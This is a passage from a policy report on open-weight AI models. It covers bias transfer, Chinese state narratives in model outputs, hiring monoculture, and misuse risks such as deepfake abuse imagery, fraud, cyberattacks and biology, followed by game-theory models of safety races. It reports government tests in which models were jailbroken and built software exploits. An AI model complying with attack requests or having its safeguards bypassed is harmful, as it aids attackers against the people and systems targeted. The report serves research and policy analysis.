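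Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent transfer in OpenAI's closed models than in open-weight ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same limits apply. Both later papers also focus on harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they are weak evidence about hiring bias or political slant.

### Chinese government positions in the weights

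The best-known tests for state-aligned content come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. We can't tell from this ratio alone how often that happened, and it may have been rare even for the DeepSeek models.

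That autumn, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and calculated the average share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the scores from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

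The same Kimi weights can produce a mild slant in English and a much stronger one in Chinese. A company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the slant.

NIST calls these results censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points, not refusal to answer. Moonshot may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules, or the model may have learned official positions from Chinese text that repeats them. The second explanation could apply to models from any country. Ceron and colleagues mention research on the influence of Chinese state media in an open training dataset.

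CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. It carried out the DeepSeek evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they can't show whether Chinese models are more politically distorted overall, because CAISI chose to count Chinese Communist Party narratives and governments disagree about what counts as bias.

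University researchers Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs for censorship in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, using 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that had been removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The researchers based the other half on prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tibetan independence, and wrote versions for six countries.

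A model may refuse such a prompt because it asks for something harmful. To separate this from censorship, the researchers replaced each prompt with a neutral question about whether the model could discuss the topic, and counted a refusal of that question as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested showed some censorship. Only two came from Chinese developers, so the behaviour isn't confined to Chinese models. In one example, though, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a request that was sensitive in China and answered a similar one about France.

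Yadav and colleagues counted only refusals, not the selective or slanted answers that CAISI's score is meant to capture. Their study therefore doesn't replicate CAISI's work, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Neither set of results shows how much state-aligned content reaches products built on Chinese models. CAISI tested models as their developers had released them. The university study's seven models include one adapted model, a Meta Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its own model, but the finding about most models doesn't show what that training added. A more direct test would be to ask a product such as Cursor's Composer 2 and the Kimi model it came from the same questions in Chinese and in English.

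### Can later training remove a bias?

Later training sometimes greatly reduces a bias. In the hiring tests by Bone and colleagues, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 favoured white applicants over Black ones by 7.1 percentage points, and post-training cut this to 0.2 points. IBM's Granite 4 went from favouring white applicants by 6.5 points to favouring Black ones by 1 point. Among the other eight models, the average racial gap hardly changed.

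Granite 4 also shows the risk of checking for only one problem. Its base version treated older and younger applicants alike, but after post-training it favoured younger ones by 10 percentage points. A company that tested only for racial bias would have seen an improvement and missed the new age bias. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and found that its age bias grew when the developer fine-tuned it on example answers. That stage also improved the model's matching of applicants to jobs more than any other, so skipping it would mean losing that improvement.

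The developers did this training themselves, and a company adapting one of their models may have less data and expertise. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies create their own fine-tuning data instead of relying on common public datasets. This might stop all the products from failing the same people, though it wouldn't necessarily make any single product fairer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about particular individuals, so the change needn't make the products less accurate.

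### Are closed models any different?

Closed models can create the same monoculture. Employers used pymetrics's models through the company's platform, and the résumé tests by Kim and colleagues included closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one hiring vendor, HireVue.

As with other flaws, closed and open-weight models differ mainly in who can correct the bias. A closed model's developer can correct it for every customer, although a bad update would also reach them all at once. Companies that use an open-weight model have to retrain their own copies, but this allows their products to become less alike.

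Regulators would need to compare products to find a shared bias in either kind of model. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied correlations between models or the effects of several companies using the same model. Some of the data already exist, because public leaderboards test hundreds of models on the same questions.

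## How much harm comes from models that anyone can download?

People were running scams, faking sexual images and breaking into computers long before open-weight models existed, so researchers try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This risk varies a lot by type of harm. Open image models have clearly made sexual abuse worse, while the evidence of added harm from fraud and biological weapons is much weaker.

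Suppose criminals use an open-weight model in 100 successful frauds. If 90 of these would have succeeded anyway, with a closed model or with messages the criminals wrote themselves, the release added 10 frauds. If banks use the same model to stop 15 other frauds, the release has reduced fraud overall.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the assessment into six steps:

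1. Identify who might misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Work out how easily defences could adapt, including defences that use the same models.
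6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A model may write scam emails faster than a person could, but the emails still have to get past the same spam filters, so more scam emails won't necessarily mean more victims. Showing that a model can write such emails is therefore only the first step in assessing whether its release increases harm. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they don't establish by themselves that open release adds to it.

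The result also depends on what the open-weight model is compared with. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little to what a web search provides. A comparison with a closed model has to account for how well the closed model's safeguards work, since people can get around those too. The test also doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

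The US government reached a similar view in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, considered whether to restrict open-weight models, monitor them while preparing to act, or accept them. The *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* section of its report advised against restrictions and in favor of monitoring. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

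NTIA wanted the government to monitor the lag between closed and open-weight models, among other things, according to the Benton Institute's summary of *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA left it to later work to define the benchmarks that might justify action. The lag is now about three to seven months, but without such a benchmark, that isn't enough to determine whether the government should act.

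### Sexual images of adults and children

Fake sexual images are the clearest case of added harm. People could already make them with Photoshop or face-swapping tools, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open image models made this worse because anyone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, other people can use it without any skill. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but anyone running an open model can easily bypass its safeguards.

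Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two hosting sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, and found almost 35,000 of these fine-tuned variants that were meant to produce images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants analyzed more closely, 96 percent depicted women, with no sign that the women had consented. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

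For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images. They worked from the variants' names, descriptions and tags, so they can't say how many sexual images people made. Some users may have wanted ordinary pictures of a celebrity, but many variants had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, even though Civitai prohibits sexually explicit images of real people. The count also leaves out variants that people share privately.

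The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes sexual images of children, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14 percent more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts put 65 percent of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos made without AI. AI-generated material is still a small share of the child abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

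In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). However, 2025 seems to have been a low year for still images. If the IWF counted the same way throughout, its totals imply about 7,000 still images in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, when videos made up a much larger share of the total. Even so, the rate in early 2026 was around 80 percent above the 2024 rate. The counts include only what analysts find and assess, so wider searches could also raise them.

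These totals cover every kind of AI tool. The IWF says some companies have launched AI services without adequate safeguards, so closed models may account for part of the increase. The evidence about open models is more specific. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 models, some of them trained to produce likenesses of identified abuse victims. Many models of this kind are small add-on files that work only with a base model's weights, and offenders can run them offline.

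A British helpline received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that people may have made some of the images with ordinary editing software.

The evidence therefore shows that open release adds to this harm, for both adults and children, but it does not show what share of the images come from open models. Offenders already have the earlier image models, so withholding the next one would prevent only the harm that comes from its being better, for example at making video. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical to act against variants tailored for abuse and the sites that distribute them.

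### Fraud and cybercrime

Criminals advertise AI tools that may not work, or that may be a closed model under another name. Kapoor and colleagues found advertisements on the dark web for tools that supposedly detect software flaws automatically, but couldn't tell whether the tools used open-weight models. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this task with an open-weight model.

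The 411 malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub are better evidence than advertisements, because their code uses or recommends a modified model. But we can't tell from them whether anyone lost money. A documented case of added harm would need a victim, evidence that an open-weight model helped, and some reason to think the criminal couldn't have committed the crime with another tool.

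That last condition is hard to meet for much fraud. A fake message from a bank looks like ordinary business writing, so a closed model may write it without recognising the purpose. Spam filters also work the same way on messages from either kind of model. Compared with a closed model, an open-weight model therefore seems to add little harm here.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may add to harm by making criminals harder to catch, because someone who runs a model at home has no account for a developer to monitor or close. This also makes cases involving these models harder to document, so a shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

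No one has proven that open release has increased fraud and cybercrime. Kapoor and colleagues published their review in February 2024, when open-weight models were much less capable. They also looked closely at only one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws, and wrote that malware needs a separate analysis.

### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can do in a cyberattack

Capability tests can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released on 16 June 2026. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with a known flaw in it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score reflects how far the model gets with each. Another, CTF-Archive, uses difficult security puzzles.

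| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working attack without an openly malicious purpose, so an attacker may not need to remove the safeguards.

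A month later, CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested the next leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. GLM-5.2's score here differs by three points from its score in CAISI's earlier report, so small differences between the two assessments mean little.

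The gap was wider for the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into all of it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times.

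One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a failed attempt on a real company might alert it. The simulation had no active defenders, didn't penalise the models for setting off alarms and contained a deliberately built route through the network. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone gives it access to the network.

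For these capability tests, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests. The public versions have those safeguards, so the scores overstate what a criminal could easily get from them. A criminal can choose between a weaker open-weight model that nobody monitors and a stronger closed model that may refuse and whose developer may be watching. Even an open-weight model that is far behind adds a lot to what criminals can do if the closed models' safeguards work well, but it adds much less if those safeguards are easy to get around.

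Open-weight models have also improved since these tests. If the finding that the House committees cite is right, Zhipu's newest may match Mythos Preview at building exploits. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. Defenders may still have better access, since the strongest models are closed, but a small company with no security staff is less likely to use them. Open release is therefore likely to add to cyberattacks, especially on poorly defended targets, though these tests don't show that it has done so yet.

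### Biology

Biological weapons are the hardest case to judge from past harm. If an attack that killed a million people had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, but there would be a 99.9 percent chance of no such attack in ten years. Researchers therefore rely on tests of whether AI makes dangerous work easier.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, from 2024, in which language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

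Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in a trial published in February 2026. They assigned novices at random to work with or without AI models, so a difference in results is unlikely to reflect a difference in skill. They found no significant difference between the groups in the outcome the trial was mainly designed to measure. The models may still have helped, since a trial can miss a modest effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help.

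In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were, but it didn't measure their accuracy, and a long, confident answer containing a mistake might set an attacker back.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that defence against a biological attack would be much slower than the attack. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If he is right, open release would do badly on the fifth step of the marginal-risk test, because defences couldn't adapt in time. But his argument depends on models that can give that help, and neither the trial nor CAISI's tests establish that open-weight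 models can. The added risk from biology is therefore unproven, but the possible harm is so large that the lack of proof is only modestly reassuring.

### What openness offers

Much of what outsiders know about AI models depends on published weights. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Bone and colleagues could trace hiring bias to later training because developers had published models from before and after that training. Kapoor and colleagues write that closed developers regularly retire old models, which can make experiments impossible to repeat. They also write that closed developers' safeguards can block legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online. Even with published weights, researchers often need the training data to find out where a bias came from.

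Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, and a bank can fine-tune a model on confidential documents without sharing them. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, and a company that has the weights can keep using a model after its developer raises prices or goes out of business.

Openness can also spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model alone decides which topics the model will cover, and every customer has to accept that decision. A company or public institution can set different rules for an open-weight model. Competition between companies that adapt and host the same model can also lower prices. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights would do much to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips, and few organisations can afford to train a large model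 from scratch.

Some of these benefits would be hard to get any other way. A closed developer can cut its prices or give researchers special access, but it can withdraw that access later. A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, which is a problem if the model is dangerous but protects users who depend on a harmless one.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

More than 200 companies and organisations have signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website dated 24 July. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), which calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign.

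The signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights after publishing them, but they argue that closed models aren't safe by default either. Attackers can breach or misuse them, and outsiders may be unable to detect their faults. If society relies on a few closed models, one failure could affect many people. They also argue that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses first. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to aim any protections at demonstrated harms.

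In Anthropic's reply (2026), Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban. He agrees that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. He adds that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

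Amodei rejects two claims in the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The evidence on particular harms supports his caution about general claims. An open model can help a company find flaws in its own software, but it does very little to help a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

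Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and many other signatories host such models or build products on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models could benefit from closer scrutiny of their open rivals. OpenAI went on to sign the letter despite its warnings.

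The two sides differ most over when to act. A rule that requires demonstrated harm would already allow action on sexual images. In biology, it might allow action only after an attack, when nobody could withdraw the weights. Testing before release avoids that problem, but it would burden open developers more, even under identical rules. A closed developer whose model fails a biology test can add a filter and release it, while an open developer would have to either find a safeguard that users can't remove or keep the weights private.

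## Why would rivals who all want safety still cut it?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the pressure to release products first can lead companies to spend less on safety than any of them would like. It describes this as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful.

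Whether companies can solve the problem depends largely on how much one of them gains by cutting corners on safety while the others don't. Two standard games from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, show how the size of that gain matters.

### Two games with different outcomes

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep a safety rule. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

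In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains most by breaking the rule while its rival keeps it:

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the rule | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Trust doesn't help, because A would break the rule even if it were certain B would keep it.

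In an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, the best outcome for each company is that both keep the rule:

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the rule | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to keep the rule if B does, and to break it if B doesn't. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping the rule. Keeping it is worth 4p to A on average, and breaking it is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A keeps the rule only if p is above one half. Two companies that both want safety can therefore still break the rule because each thinks the other probably will.

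Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust (p in this example), a larger benefit when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that breaks the rule alone, and a worse result when everyone breaks it. Changing the payoffs can turn one game into the other. The prisoner's dilemma in the first table becomes an assurance game if lawsuits or lost customers cut the gain from breaking the rule alone from 4 to 2. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a company that breaks the rule today can expect its rivals to retaliate.

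Some AI executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and model two firms whose research raises their own profits but also the chance of a disaster that ends profits for both. When the danger is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

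In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the danger is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so two firms facing the same danger could race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

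These models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. If they don't, a firm that sees a high risk may be willing to stop but can't count on a rival that sees a low risk to stop too.

Also, fear of disaster deters a company only if stopping would make the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player, winner-takes-all race in which the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect either player's decision, because each player suffers it whoever causes it. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because in their models a firm can respond when it sees its rival stop.

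### How a lead buys safety

The payoff tables treat safety as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival winning. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

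Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's safety level s and its lead in capability over the second team d. To win, the second team must set its own safety below s − d. It compares two options:

- **Undercut the leader.** Its AI then works with a probability just below s − d, so this option is worth about s − d.
- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the second team, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

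Undercutting is better if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore can't set its safety level above d/e without being undercut. A lower level would add risk without helping it win, so the leader chooses d/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

For example, suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If e is 1, the leader sets its safety level at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

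If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, then on average n teams divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the leader's average lead is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity this is also the leader's average safety level, so the average risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 67 percent with two teams and 90 percent with nine. The paper's general formula gives the same answers. If e is 0.5, it gives 42 percent with two teams and 80 percent with nine.

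Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They vary how much capability matters as well. If it ranges from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a team that gives up all its precautions gains only a tenth of the range. At full enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Capability range | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
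|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 9 | 0 to 1 | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 9 | 0 to 10 | 0% | 3.9% | 35% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, which ranges from 0 to 10, the risk is lower with five teams than with two. At full enmity, such a team takes every precaution if its capability is higher than the number of teams, so the winner cuts safety only when every team's capability is below that number. The chance of this is 4 percent with two teams and 3 percent with five, and when the winner does cut safety, it cuts less on average with five teams than with two. With nine teams, the chance is 39 percent, so the risk rises again.

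In the 0-to-10 case, the paper's formula gives a risk of zero until there are more than ten teams, which contradicts the paper's claim that extra teams always increase the danger when nobody has any information.

These percentages are based on an assumed single race with one winner, in which teams can gain ground by giving up safety, so they are not forecasts. Full enmity is also an extreme assumption, because it means a team sees a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. The more useful result is that close competition is dangerous even when every team would rather avoid a disaster, though less dangerous when teams mind losing less.

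### When one breach is enough

A rule can also fail because many developers have to keep it, even if none of them is racing. If each of three developers has a 95 percent chance of keeping a rule, independently of the others, the chance that all three keep it is 86 percent. With 20 developers, that chance falls to 36 percent. To bring it back to 86 percent, each of the 20 would need about a 99.2 percent chance of keeping the rule.

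This matters most when a single breach causes most of the damage. If 19 developers withhold a dangerous capability and the twentieth releases an open-weight model that has it, anyone can download it. Testing customer-service chatbots for bias is different, because compliance by 19 developers out of 20 may prevent most of the harm.

Developers' choices probably aren't independent, though, because in an assurance game one developer's breach gives the others a reason to follow. If developers tend to keep or break a rule together, the chance that all 20 keep it is higher than 36 percent, but when one breaks it, more of the others do too.

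### More companies in the race

Later models mostly support the view that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work. When the same resources are spread across more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

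*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why companies move too fast. A company that speeds up has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it creates by doing so. With three companies, each considers only about a third of the added danger when it decides how fast to go.

Gan estimates how racing affects the risk of catastrophe from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the pace that would be best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent.

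Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the improvement is only as reliable as that scenario. The direction of the effects is more informative. Adding companies makes each less willing to wait and, in Gan's calculations, raises total risk. If only one company slows to the joint pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that covers everyone.

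Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience first. They also find that premature releases are more likely when companies' technologies are similar. If that is right, companies that build on the same open-weight model may be more inclined to rush than companies with very different models, although Choi and colleagues don't appear to have had this case in mind.

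### What rivals know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities can reduce competition if countries discover they are far apart in capability, but gives them reason to compete harder if they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

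Fudenberg and Koh make a stronger case for openness about capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival finds out. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks an understanding to hold back build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so restraint is harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that learn too slowly of each other's decisions may never stop.

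But faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait. If the firm will soon know whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, better transparency can at first make an early stop impossible to sustain, then make it possible again once detection is fast enough.

The results differ partly because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how hard they compete. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use that information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the model with repeated competition fits them better, and the case for disclosure is stronger than the 2013 model implies.

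How a country behaves when it is behind matters too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when countries use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. The danger is greater when a capable country is behind a very hostile rival, because it may use the technology before catching up. A gap of three to seven months between open-weight and closed models suggests that China is behind but capable, so by this analysis the danger depends heavily on how hostile the relationship is.

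### When compulsory safety would help

A race may not always call for regulation, because careful development can delay useful products. For some products, the delay may be worse than the risk.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. They work out separately when safe development is best for the group and when it would spread without outside pressure. The case for a law requiring safety is strongest when safety is best for the group but wouldn't spread by itself. Such a law adds little if safety would spread anyway, and does harm if the group would be better off taking the risk.

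Suppose a product that a company rushes out is worth 10 to society if it works and nothing if it fails, while one developed safely but more slowly is worth 9. If rushed products fail 30 percent of the time, they are worth 7 on average, and society gains from a rule that requires the slower approach. If they fail 5 percent of the time, they are worth 9.5 on average, and the same rule makes society worse off. This argument against regulation is weak for the most dangerous models, because a failure that harms many people would be worth much less than nothing.

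### Open release inside a race

A company gains less from leading if its rivals can copy it. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can get ahead, so none benefits from moving faster than the others. Each company's research also advances all the others, so each faces all the danger that its own research creates. The companies then slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, without any agreement.

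Real releases are very different from this. Gan notes that they come with a delay, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what the companies publish. Gan's calculations include the danger of a catastrophic failure or loss of control during development, but not the harm people do with a model after downloading it.

Models of misuse give less favourable results. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) concludes that publicly releasing AI that can find software flaws leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which both sides keep improving and neither gets ahead. In its model, society does better with a temporary gap in capability, because protection depends on the gap rather than on how capable everyone is. The evidence is thin, because a panel of language models estimated the capabilities used in the calculations.

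Both results could be right. If every company has the same technology, none of them gains by rushing, but attackers then have the same technology as defenders. Giving defenders a head start also has limits. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), its value depends on whether attackers can find a substitute for the model, how many defenders get access to it and whether they use it.

### Can safety help a company win?

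In race models, safety usually slows a company down and brings it little in return. But customers may pay more for a safer product, and unsafe products can lead to lawsuits and a bad reputation. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

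These pressures work less well for AI. Customers often can't tell how safe a model is, and many of the people it could harm aren't customers. A bank has good reason to pay for a coding assistant that won't delete its records, but it gains little from paying extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerable amounts on preventing many kinds of accident. But it finds that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that a company's business model can raise or lower its customers' demand for safety. The race model is therefore most convincing for rare disasters and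 harm to outsiders, and least convincing for faults that a paying customer would notice.

### Does one winner take everything?

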